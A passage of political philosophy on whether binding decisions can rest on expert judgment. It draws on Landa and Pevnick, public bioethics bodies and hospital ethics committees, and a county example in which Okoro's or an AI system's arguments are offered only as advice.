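Landa and Pevnick argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a form of expert rule, by mechanisms that avoid Estlund's objections, so people don't have to choose between democracy and expert rule. For example, the county's voters could elect Okoro after hearing the debates. The retired nurse would then have to accept Okoro's decisions because Okoro had won the election, not because Okoro was the better judge. Persuasiveness would still help Okoro win, but the voters could later vote Okoro out.

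Public bodies that deal with ethics mostly give advice. In 1974, the United States Congress set up a national commission to make recommendations about research on human subjects. In Britain, the independent Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes reports on new medical questions. These bodies explain their recommendations, which are often compromises between members who disagree. Governments seldom adopt everything they propose, and remain responsible for whatever becomes law.

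A hospital's ethics committee can stop a researcher from starting a study even if he finds the committee's reasons unconvincing. This power comes from the law and the hospital's rules, and he can usually appeal. He can accept that somebody has to make these decisions without believing that the committee's members are better moral judges than he is.

The county could likewise publish Okoro's arguments, or an AI system's, and leave families free to reject them. To make decisions binding, it would need a justification that the retired nurse could accept, such as the need to settle disputes before a parent's health gets worse. It would also need fair procedures and a right of appeal.
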